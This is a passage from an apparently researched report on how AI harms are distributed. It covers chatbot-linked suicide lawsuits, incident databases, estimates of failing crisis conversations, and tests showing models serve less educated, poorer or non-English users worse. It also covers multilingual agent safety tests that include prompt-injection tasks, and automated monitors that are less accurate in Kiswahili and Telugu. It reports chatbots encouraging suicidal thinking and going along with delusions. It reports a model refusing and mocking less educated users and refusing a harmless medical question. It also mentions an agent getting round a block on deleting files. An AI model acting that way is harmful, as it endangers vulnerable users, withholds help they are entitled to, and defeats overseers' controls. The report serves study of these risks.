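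The victims in these cases include people with mental and physical illnesses. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who says that ChatGPT drew him deeper into the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a case in which the parents of a Chinese woman allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive.

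Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon who died in April 2026, had few apparent disadvantages. His father is a civil engineer. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), an American litigation and advocacy organisation, say that he was top of his class and had no history of mental illness. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes him as the peacemaker among his friends. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and, after he began expressing suicidal thoughts, romanticised death instead of ending the conversation.

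These descriptions come mainly from people who are suing, and their lawyers have reason to stress good health where they can, because a defendant will probably blame an existing illness. Still, if the account of Mathias is broadly right, this kind of harm can happen without poverty, poor schooling or illness. Being young might be enough, and the six adults in the November suits suggest that even youth is not necessary.

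Mengesha and colleagues observe that most of the high-profile suicides blamed on chatbots involve teenagers. Yet teenagers were a small minority in the seven suits filed in November. The press may find a child's death more newsworthy, or those suits may be unusual. Either way, the ages of the best-known victims are a poor guide to the ages of victims in general.

### From a death to a lawsuit

Before a family can sue, someone has to suspect the chatbot, find the conversations, persuade a lawyer to take the case and bring it before a court with jurisdiction over the company. Lawyers may accept only a narrow range of cases. *AI Chatbot Injury and Wrongful Death Lawyers*, an appeal for clients by the American law firm Rafferty Domnick Cunningham & Yaffa, is limited to people who used GPT-4o between 13 May 2024 and 13 February 2026. The user must have died by suicide after significant interaction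 with the chatbot, or gone to hospital after a psychiatric crisis that the chatbot allegedly made worse.

The hospital requirement excludes people who went through the same crisis at home because they had no insurance or feared the bill, though it is understandable, since medical records make an injury easier to prove. The dates also exclude people. Mathias Habib began to express suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, so his family would probably have had to find another firm.

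The firm calls the conversation history "essential", so a parent who cannot unlock a dead child's phone, or a patient who deleted the chats in embarrassment after recovering, may have suffered the same harm and still have no case. Someone must also think to check the chats. Habib told Focal News that his family had never worried about the technology. Lebanese police examined his son's devices, but the family says it went three months without information. Habib eventually reached lawyers in the United States.

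Money matters less at this stage than one might expect, because Edelson works on contingency and clients pay nothing unless they win. Families who could never afford an hourly fee can therefore sue, but the lawyer's income depends on the size of the award. Rafferty Domnick Cunningham & Yaffa list lost income among the things that can affect damages, so other things being equal, a client who earned $150,000 a year is a better prospect than one who earned $15,000. Lost income cannot be the only consideration, since lawyers have taken on many teenagers' cases, where there were no lost wages to claim.

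Suing in California is harder for foreign families. Some have sued there, including the Habibs and the Canadian mother in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Nobody knows how many others tried to find an American lawyer and failed.

The plaintiffs are therefore not a representative sample of victims. They may include too few poor people or foreigners, but we can't tell from the list by how much. The number of suits grew from seven in a single batch to 33, but law firms were advertising for clients during those months, so the growth doesn't show that chatbots became more dangerous.

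Lawsuits by American states avoid part of this problem, since an attorney general can sue without waiting for a victim to hire a lawyer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, with examples that include suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. If the states obtain internal documents about how often such conversations occur, these cases could reveal more about ordinary users than even many individual suits would.

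### News reports, medical records and harm to children

Journalists can find people who never reach a lawyer. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times counted nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count shows that these crises affected more than a handful of families, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, and it includes only people whose stories reached a newspaper.

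Medical records depend less on publicity. For *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. They found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot had harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Denmark funds psychiatric care through taxes, so a patient's income should affect this count much less than it affects a list of American plaintiffs.

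Thirty-eight is still likely an undercount. Clinicians had no duty to ask about chatbots, and many patients probably never mentioned them. Everyone in the records already had contact with psychiatric services, so the search cannot show how much illness raises the risk, or whether chatbots can cause delusions in people who were previously well.

The largest collection of AI incidents involving children comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the three public incident databases. It contains 1,331 incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Sexualised or exploitative images account for 447 of them. Psychological harm was the main harm to the child in 409, of which the researchers labelled 69 as self-harm and 79 as addiction or compulsive use.

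The figure of 69 is not a count of chatbot-related suicides, because Jiao and colleagues classify deaths separately, as physical harm, including that of a 14-year-old who died after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. The psychological category also covers systems other than chatbots, such as TikTok's recommendation algorithm. A better indication of chatbots' role is the 146 incidents in which the researchers named excessive reliance on a system, or a misleadingly human design, as the main failure.

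The collection cannot show which children suffer most. The researchers did not record the country, the provider, the child's role in the incident or who first reported it, and their published data fields do not include family income. They note that the collection contains no child's own account. Although they excluded duplicates, some may remain, since 86% of the incidents come from the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases remained.

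### An estimate for American users

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate how often chatbots fail in conversations about suicide, including failures that no one reports to the databases. A conversation counts as a failure if an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They have no direct count, so they multiply several published figures.

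The researchers first estimated the number of American chatbot users. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and roughly 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% of them were in the United States. The researchers scaled these figures up to cover other chatbots, using each one's share of web traffic, and got about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

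Next they apply a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For 243 million users, that is about 365,000 people a week. Adding up the weeks in each year, they estimate roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The last step is to estimate the failure rate. From OpenAI's test results, the researchers infer that about 60% of answers were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as the company replaced its default model. That makes about 2.4 million failing conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of two-thirds even though the share that failed fell from 60% to about 33%. On these figures, roughly four-fifths of the failures in 2025 happened before August.

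The total depends on some strong assumptions. OpenAI's 0.15% describes ChatGPT users at one point in time, but the estimate applies it to two years and to every other chatbot. The same person may also have several such conversations in a week. The failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI calls "challenging", so they probably overstate the failure rate in ordinary ones. There is no suitable test result for the first months of 2024, because GPT-4o did not come out until May. The true total could easily be half or twice the estimate.

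The estimate is best read as a count of conversations in which a chatbot fell short of its maker's standard with someone who might have been in danger. Not all of these failures will have led to injury, because some users will have ignored a bad answer or turned to a friend.

The downward trend in the failure rate is more believable than the totals, but the researchers are cautious about that too. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, they gave a 58.6% weight to the explanation that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and 9.8% to the explanation that both grew. The remaining 31.6% was inconclusive.

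An average can fall while one group fares worse. Suppose that teenagers on companion apps, which offer personas to befriend, have 200,000 of the 4 million conversations in 2024 and 1 million of the 12 million in 2025. The totals in this example match the estimate, but the split between the groups is invented:

| Failing conversations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers on companion apps | 120,000 of 200,000 (60%) | 750,000 of 1 million (75%) |
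| Everyone else | 2.28 million of 3.8 million (60%) | 3.25 million of 11 million (30%) |
| All users | 2.4 million of 4 million (60%) | 4 million of 12 million (33%) |

The failure rate in the teenagers' conversations rises by a quarter, and the number of their conversations that fail rises more than sixfold. The overall failure rate still falls by almost half, because most conversations are with other users.

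Mengesha and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Companion apps are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with what users say, yet the estimate applies ChatGPT's failure rate to them. Character.AI alone grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Failure rates could also be different for isolated people. OpenAI acknowledges that its models can become less reliable in long conversations, though newer ones do better, and people with no one else to talk to may well have longer conversations. No published figures show how failure rates vary with users' circumstances.

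### Whether models answer some users worse

Most comparisons between groups are unreliable because neither the groups' exposure nor the number of unrecorded failures is known. Experiments can remove both unknowns. A researcher can send a model the same question, presented once as coming from a professor and once as coming from a farm worker with little schooling, and record every answer. Apart from chance, any difference between the answers comes from the model.

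*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) was an influential early test of whether chatbots answer less accurately for some users. The researchers put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3. The questions covered school science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers, with the largest drop for users who were both. On the science questions, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant.

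Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users more often, almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Claude sometimes withheld an answer that it gave correctly to other users.

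The experiment was artificial, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. Few people introduce themselves with a paragraph about their village before asking a science question, and language models wrote most of the biographies, which tend to be caricatures. AI companies have also replaced all three models several times since then, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Newer tests are needed to find out whether newer models behave the same way.

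Tests from 2025 gave conflicting results. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that irrelevant details about the user could still lower a model's accuracy. In one example, a model refused to answer a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease, treating it as a request for medical advice, but answered correctly when given no information about the person. But in *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), which tested predictions of drug side effects, a medical version of Llama 3 was less accurate for postgraduates and people with private insurance than for people with less education or unstable housing. A simple bias against disadvantaged users should not produce this reversal.

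Income had a more consistent effect in *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), which asked four models to explain science and mathematics to students with different profiles. All four gave simpler explanations to students from low-income families, in both Indian and American settings. The gap ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations, or from small to large by the usual convention. Caste, race and gender mostly made no significant difference. Simpler explanations can help a struggling student, but the models inferred ability from family income, so a gifted student from a poor family would get less demanding material without knowing it.

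The most recent of these tests varies the fluency of requests instead of using biographies. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese-speaking users' requests for writing help and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but less fluent requests received worse answers overall.

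Zhou and colleagues rated fluency on several four-point scales, such as vocabulary and the development of ideas. Each step up a scale raised the quality of the answer by between 0.04 and 0.14 points out of five, while using a model ten times as large raised it by about 0.21 points. Each step is a small gain, but a weak writer may be several steps lower on more than one scale. The evidence is limited because a language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters. The study also covered only the first reply, though users can ask again, and it left out the closed models behind the most popular chatbots.

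Taken together, these results make it likely that some current models serve some disadvantaged users slightly worse, with the best evidence for weak written English and low income. They say little about delusions or suicide. A dull cover letter is not a control failure, and none of these experiments tested how a model treats a user in crisis. It would be easy to run one that did, by giving the same distressed messages to a model in fluent and in broken English. (Safety also varies between languages, which is a larger problem than fluency in one of them.)

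### Chatbots as the only help available

A chatbot may be the only help some people can get. A therapist can cost more than $100 an hour and have no appointments for weeks, while a chatbot is cheap or free and available at any hour. If chatbots help more people without other support than they harm, restrictions could hurt the people they are meant to protect.

Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support, and another survey in which 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Frequent use does not prove that chatbots help, since people also return to things that are bad for them.

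A randomised trial is better evidence. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot, a chatbot the researchers had built for treatment, and the others went on a waiting list. After four weeks, the Therabot group's symptoms had improved considerably more. The comparison with a waiting list suits this argument because many people's alternative is no treatment. But staff monitored the Therabot conversations, and someone who confides in a general chatbot has neither that monitoring nor a chatbot designed for treatment.

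Evidence about suicide itself is weaker. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. That figure may not hold for users in general, because the survey reached only people who were still using the app, and those the app had harmed were more likely to have left.

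Neither study shows that disadvantaged people gain the most. The clearest support for that idea comes from an unrelated use of chatbots. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) measured how much better a party matched a voter's own views when a language model recommended it. The predicted gain was 32% larger for the least educated voters than for the most educated, and 43% larger for the voters least interested in politics than for the most interested, because people who already know the parties' positions have less to learn. The same could hold for questions about tenancy law or a hospital letter. It may not hold for a person in a mental health crisis, for whom the way the chatbot responds to distress matters more than a gap in knowledge.

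The reply is therefore plausible, and probably right for many everyday uses. It also shows that a chatbot does harm if it becomes too cautious to answer a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease, most of all to people who have no doctor to ask. Habib's father grants that AI will benefit humanity, but he objects, in a statement that Tech Justice Law published, that none of those benefits come from a conversation with a 15-year-old. A large benefit to adults does not answer his objection, because a gain for one group does not compensate another.

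Mengesha and colleagues write that a full analysis would have to count net harm, the harm chatbots cause minus the harm they prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 of the 12 million conversations in 2025 caused a serious injury and two in 100,000 prevented one. Chatbots would then have caused 120 serious injuries and prevented 240. If teenagers accounted for 60 of the injuries caused and only 20 of those prevented, chatbots would have done net harm to teenagers even though they benefited users as a whole.

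Nobody has real numbers to replace these invented ones. A lawsuit or a news report can document a death after a conversation with a chatbot, but a suicide that did not happen leaves no record, so public evidence will always make harm easier to see than help. A trial could measure both, but it would be expensive. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Researchers would need more than 300,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of that rate within a year. They could use fewer if they recruited people at high risk or counted hospital visits instead of deaths.

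The comparison would also have to reflect what each person would have done without the chatbot. One teenager might have seen a school counsellor, while another might have turned to an internet forum that encourages self-harm. For a net figure that is fair to people with few resources, researchers would need records of those alternatives, along with age, illness, income and education, so that they could calculate the figure separately for each group.

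## Countries with weak oversight and languages with little data

Incident databases rarely record a victim's income or education, but many entries can be matched to a country. From February 2020 to July 2026, African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database. These figures come from *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026), a post on the AI Incident Database's blog. Both shares look very low, because Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. Most of the African incidents involve deepfakes, scams and fraud.

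### Africa's share of AI use

A continent with few AI users should have few AI failures, so population is a poor measure of exposure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The figure was 23.1% in South Africa, 14.8% in Egypt, 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya and 7.6% in Ethiopia. Weighted by population, the African countries average about 11%. Africa has roughly a sixth of the world's working-age people, so it has about a tenth of the world's AI users.

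Some of these figures are less precise than they look. Microsoft gives the same figure, 10.1%, for twelve West African countries, including Nigeria, and 7.6% for eight countries in and around East Africa, including Ethiopia. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries for which it lacks enough data, so the Nigerian figure is probably a regional average. A 2025 World Bank working paper found that only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, which is far below Microsoft's figures, though that estimate covers a single product at an earlier date.

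Visits measure the amount of use better than a count of users does. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often in May 2025 as those in low-income countries. They visited 8 times as often as users in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as often as those in upper-middle-income ones. If African internet users match the average for their countries' income groups, Africa accounts for about 4% of visits. The same rough method gives middle-income countries about 42% of visits worldwide, which fits the figure of over 40% in the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

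| Measure | Africa's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Population | about 18% |
| People who use generative AI | about 10% |
| Visits to ChatGPT | about 4% |
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 4.2% |
| Incidents in the OECD monitor | 1.3% |

The AI Incident Database holds less than a quarter of the African incidents one would expect from the continent's population, but about as many as one would expect from its visits to ChatGPT. The OECD monitor holds fewer than expected on every measure.

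None of this separates the failure rate from the reporting rate. If Africa has 10% of the use and 4.2% of the records, its recorded incidents per unit of use are about 42% of the world average. Systems there could fail 42% as often as average, with failures reported at the average rate, or they could fail twice as often, with failures reported at about a fifth of the average rate.

The two databases' figures for the same continent also differ by a factor of three, so at least part of the shortfall in the OECD's figure must come from how the databases select incidents. Iradukunda notes that the AI Incident Database scans African news outlets and fact-checking services, which probably explains some of its larger share.

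### What the African records contain

The percentages imply fewer than 80 African entries in the AI Incident Database and about 250 in the OECD monitor, given the databases' current sizes. Deepfakes, scams and fraud are forms of misuse, so the number of recorded control failures is smaller still, and too small to estimate how often agents fail in Africa.

AI use is also the wrong measure of exposure for most of these cases. A politician whose face appears in a fake video, or a pensioner who sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice, may never have used AI. Exposure to deepfakes depends more on having a phone and a social media account. People risk having a database deleted when they give an agent access to it, which far fewer people in Africa do.

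The most serious recent African case is also one of misuse. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report that found Boko Haram, a terrorist group active around Lake Chad, had extensively used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other widely available models to plan attacks and design weapons. The models' safeguards failed to prevent this, but people directed the harm. The case is strong evidence that serious harm occurs in poorly monitored places, but it is not evidence that agents disobey their users more often there.

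Iradukunda suggests that misuse dominates the records because it is easier to discover. A fake video spreads in public, and fact-checkers look for such videos, while a faulty system inside a ministry or a bank may leave no public trace. This is plausible, but low use of agents would produce the same pattern. The post gives no comparable breakdown for other continents, so misuse may dominate everywhere.

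Database labels can also hide a system's failure when the entry involves misuse. The AI Incident Database entry *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South* concerns tools meant to detect faked images. Their training data favours the English language and Western faces, so they reportedly work less well on material from elsewhere. The people who make the fakes are misusing AI, but nobody directed the detectors to miss them. A machine classifier nevertheless filed the whole entry under malicious actors and misuse, and marked the harm as intentional. Anyone who used that label to filter out misuse would also remove one of the few entries about a system that works worse in poorer countries.

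### Early tests of safety by language

Experiments can compare languages as well as users' backgrounds, and neither comparison relies on reports. Many people in weakly governed regions speak low-resource languages, which have little text available for training and testing AI systems.

The concern goes back to 2023, when researchers found that GPT-4 and other models of that period complied with harmful requests substantially more often in low-resource languages than in English. In one study, safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in well-resourced languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, summarises these findings.

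AI companies have replaced those models, but the likely cause remains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded to work on safety, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks, it adds, cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The gap for African languages is so basic that the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) set out to establish which of them are ready to be included in a safety benchmark.

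The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that safe behaviour learned in languages with plenty of training data often weakens in others. It also cites evidence that a model's refusals in different languages share some internal structure. If so, training in English should partly carry over, and the loss of safety may be smaller than the lack of training data suggests.

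The loss is hard to measure because a model that writes a language badly can look safe. A garbled reply to a dangerous question doesn't help the person who asked, so a test may count it as a refusal. *AfriGuard* (2026) therefore scored the quality of answers as well as their safety. English answers mostly did well on both, while answers in African languages were more often unsafe and badly written. Tests that count only refusals may overstate safety in these languages.

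*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) adds that such tests miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous belief. The families in the chatbot lawsuits allege something closer to this than to a failure to refuse a harmful request.

### The joint tests of agents

Most of this research concerns chatbots. The best public evidence on agents comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants from nine network members, including Kenya, tested agents in English and eight other languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

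The testers prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into each of the other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. They gave the tasks to two unnamed models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). The agents could use simulated tools, such as email and file search, so no real data could leak. Human annotators read each agent's steps and marked the task as a pass if the agent had handled it safely.

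The tasks covered three situations. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In 38, the user's request was harmless, but material the agent read while working on it contained an instruction from an attacker. The other 25 were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly. For example, a user might ask the agent to post the tweets in a file when one of them contains a password.

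These are the overall pass rates for seven of the nine languages, with the Telugu figures worked out from the reported gap to English:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

Scores across both models averaged about 40% in English, 37% in Hindi and 35% in Kiswahili. With 156 tasks, chance could move any single model's score by about eight points in either direction, and the testers ran each combination of model and language only once. The gaps between English and Hindi or Kiswahili are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. But Model A scored about 25 points lower in Telugu, which tens of millions of people speak in southern India, than in English, and that gap is too large to be explained by chance.

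Scarce data cannot explain the whole pattern. Model A did worse in Korean than in Kiswahili, even though Korean has far more digital text and South Korea is a rich country with its own AI safety institute. The Korean testers noticed that the agents tended to carry out a task straight away in Korean but more often stopped to ask for confirmation in English. Each language also had its own annotators, and some may have been stricter than others. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and put more weight on the lessons for future tests than on the scores.

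The Farsi results suggest that an agent's limited ability can hide safety problems. When an agent started on a harmful task, it often finished it in English but completed only part of it in Farsi, because it struggled to use the tools. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. Capability has improved since then, and Microsoft describes rising scores on a general knowledge test in 14 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Hindi and Bengali. A more capable agent will misunderstand fewer instructions, but it will also be able to finish more of the tasks it should not have started.

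Both models in the exercise are now old. They were available by July 2025, when the results were published (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The scores are therefore weak evidence of the size of the gap in the agents people use today.

### Weaker monitoring in some languages

Seah and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace human annotators. Two models judged the same records of agents' behaviour as the humans, and disagreed with them most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, one model disagreed on 38% of the tasks and the other on 42%. In most languages the models were also more lenient, passing behaviour that a person would have failed.

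AI companies cannot have people read millions of conversations, so they rely on automated checks. If those checks are less accurate in Kiswahili, a company could miss more failures in that language even if its agents fail at the same rate in every language. *AfriGuard* found a similar gap in models that screen text for harmful content, which performed better in English than in African languages.

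A small screening model may fix part of this problem. In the joint tests, one such model flagged more than 96% of harmful Telugu prompts, including many that the much larger agents had failed to refuse. Such screening helps against misuse, but it would not help a user whose harmless request the agent mishandles.

### Four tests of weak governance

Four questions help to check whether a country has weak oversight of AI. Must a regulator collect reports of AI failures? Can ordinary people complain to someone with the power to investigate? Do journalists cover AI closely enough to find unreported failures? Can local courts hear cases against providers based abroad?

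India, Kenya and Nigeria all have weak oversight of AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* lists six economies outside the European Union with AI laws that apply across all sectors, and none of the three is among them. They are also not among the places that Mengesha and colleagues found to require reports of AI incidents as such.

India may change this, since its technology ministry published guidelines in November 2025 that propose a national database of AI incidents. Indian organisations already have to report cyberattacks to the government within hours, including attacks on AI systems, but an agent deleting its owner's files is not a cyberattack. India does better on the second question, since consumers can use a national helpline and special consumer courts. It is less certain whether Indian courts have jurisdiction over foreign providers. When the news agency ANI sued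 OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 over copyright, the company argued that they did not.

Kenya has a data protection commissioner who takes complaints from the public, and its courts have agreed to hear cases against foreign technology companies. In April 2025 its High Court ruled that it could hear a claim that Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts that led to killings in Ethiopia. Kenya also has some technical capacity. It belongs to the international testing network, while India does not (UK AISI, 2026). For the joint tests, the Kenyan team wrote ten fraud tasks and assessed the Kiswahili results.

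Nigeria is still debating an AI law, according to the World Bank, but its consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over the company's handling of users' data. A tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. A country can therefore punish a large foreign company and still have no office that would learn of a small firm's deleted records.

All three countries have an active English-language press that covers technology, so their incidents are more likely to reach an international database than incidents in Eritrea, which has had no independent newspapers since 2001. The worst gaps in reporting are therefore less likely to be in Nigeria or Kenya than in countries that would fail all four tests, which also tend to have the fewest AI users.

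Passing a law does not guarantee oversight either. The World Bank warns against copying rules from abroad without the capacity to enforce them. Almost all of the 121 economies in its database of digital regulation have a data protection law, but only 43 require that people be told when they are subject to an automated decision. People who don't know that software made a decision are unlikely to report a bad one as an AI failure.

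Strong institutions make failures hard to ignore, even though they do not prevent them. According to the World Bank, AI-driven false accusations of child-benefit fraud in the Netherlands affected 26,000 parents and led the government to resign. The parents had courts, reporters and members of parliament who could take up their cases. In a country without these, the same system could have done as much damage without being recorded in any database.

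### Whether companies try risky products on poorer countries first

Critics of the technology industry sometimes claim that companies test risky products where rules are weak before selling them to people who could sue. One documented case close to AI is Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, which scans people's eyes to give them a digital identity. By 2022 it had signed up about half a million test users, many of them in developing countries such as Kenya and Indonesia, and it used their scans to train its recognition software. Kenya suspended the scans in August 2023. The case supports the claim about testing, but the scanner was not an AI agent, and the complaints concerned consent and privacy rather than a system acting against its developers' instructions.

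Most major AI agents launched first in rich countries. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. Google also first offered its browser agent, Project Mariner, to American subscribers on its most expensive plan. This is unsurprising because agents are expensive to run and rich customers can pay for them.

Regulation may still affect which countries get a product first. A month after the American launch, OpenAI extended Operator to India, Brazil and several rich countries, while users in the European Union had to wait, probably because of stricter regulation. But the United States has few federal rules on AI, so the first people to face Operator's risks lived in a country that was both rich and lightly regulated.

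A company may launch a product first in a poorer country for reasons unrelated to risk. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India in August 2025 before offering it elsewhere. India has very many potential customers who cannot afford American prices, which would be enough to explain the choice.

There is better evidence that poorer countries get products that nobody has tested for local conditions. *LSR* describes AI systems being used in health, law and government across Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries without safety tests in local languages. The World Bank similarly argues that countries have to adapt imported AI tools to their own languages, institutions and data. A product can therefore arrive in Lagos a year after its American launch, with its most obvious faults fixed, and still have faults that no American user would encounter.

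### The case for and against a regional skew in control failures

Most of the joint tests concern misuse or attacks, so the 25 harmless requests come closest to testing how control failures vary by language. In Kiswahili, Model A handled 18 of them safely and Model B handled 7. In English, the Japanese team counted 17 and 7. These results show no sign that Kiswahili speakers are worse off. But the scores are rough, since the Australian testers passed only 3 of Model B's answers to the same English requests.

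Telugu again looks much worse. Seah and colleagues do not report a separate Telugu score for the harmless requests, but their other scores imply that Model A handled at most 13 of the 25 properly and Model B at most 4. Most of Model A's failures were probably technical, though. In the tests on sensitive information, annotators found about 11 Telugu tasks that Model A could not complete for technical reasons, compared with one in English. Failures of this kind waste the user's time and money but do not leak sensitive information.

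How people use AI may matter as much as the language they use. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found in September 2025 that people in countries with low adoption were more likely to hand over whole tasks, even after allowing for differences in the kind of task. People in countries with high adoption more often worked through a task with the model, which gives them more chances to catch a mistake. Coding made up over half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, and coding agents caused most of the well-known deletions. India accounted for 5.8% of use of Claude's chat service in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic. Indian developers are therefore a more promising group than African users as a whole for studying whether control failures are more common per task outside rich countries.

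The best argument against a regional skew is that people in the poorest countries barely use agents. If Africa has 4% of the world's use and twice the harm rate of everywhere else, about 8% of failures would happen there. That would be unfair to those users, but the other 92% would still happen elsewhere. The test results also don't generally support assuming a doubled rate, since Kiswahili and Hindi scored close to English, and Korean scored lower than both with the stronger model.

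The evidence therefore favours a narrower claim than the one about weakly governed regions. Agents from 2025 performed clearly worse in at least one language with little data, and automated checks were less reliable in several. Whether this leads to more control failures for ordinary users is still uncertain, partly because the relevant tests used only 25 harmless requests in each language. Testers would need about 350 per language to have a good chance of detecting a difference between a 30% failure rate in one language and a 40% rate in another.

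## When a missing report is a missing warning

The tests in Telugu and Kiswahili don't settle whether agents fail some people more often because of the language they speak. Even if they do, and none of those failures reaches a database, that doesn't mean anyone has missed a warning. An engineer may learn nothing new from a deleted folder in Hyderabad after seeing the same failure in San Francisco.

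### What a report can reveal

A report of a small failure is a warning signal if it should lead people to expect a larger failure to be more likely or more severe. A report can do this by showing that a failure is possible, or how often, how severely, or under what conditions it occurs.

A single good report can establish that a failure is possible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call some of the incidents they found on X "proofs of existence", because these incidents show that behaviour known mainly from experiments also occurs in ordinary use. One post about an agent that got round a block on deleting files is enough to show that such blocks may fail. But it doesn't show how often agents do this, because posts on X leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong.

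Learning how bad a failure can get requires enough reports to include the worst cases, which may be few. Most of the harm in the X study was minor or easy to reverse, since agents worked mainly with code and data that people could restore from backups. The researchers warn against assuming that harm will stay this low, because the same behaviour would do more damage if people trusted agents with more important systems.

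The conditions under which an agent fails are even harder to establish. If every report of a deletion comes from a software developer, readers will think of deletion as a problem with coding tools, even if the same agent also deletes files when a shop assistant asks it to tidy a folder. Nobody can tell what the cases have in common without some reports from people who use agents differently.

### When one report is enough

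Suppose each failure has the same chance r of reaching a public record, and that this chance does not depend on what happens to any other failure. If the failure occurs n times, the chance that every case goes unrecorded is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reaches the record is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At a reporting rate of 2%, 200 failures give a 98% chance of at least one report, but 20 failures give only 33%. Nobody has measured the true rates for AI failures, so these figures only illustrate how the chance changes:

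| Number of failures | Reporting rate 0.2% | Reporting rate 2% | Reporting rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 33% | 88% |
| 200 | 33% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

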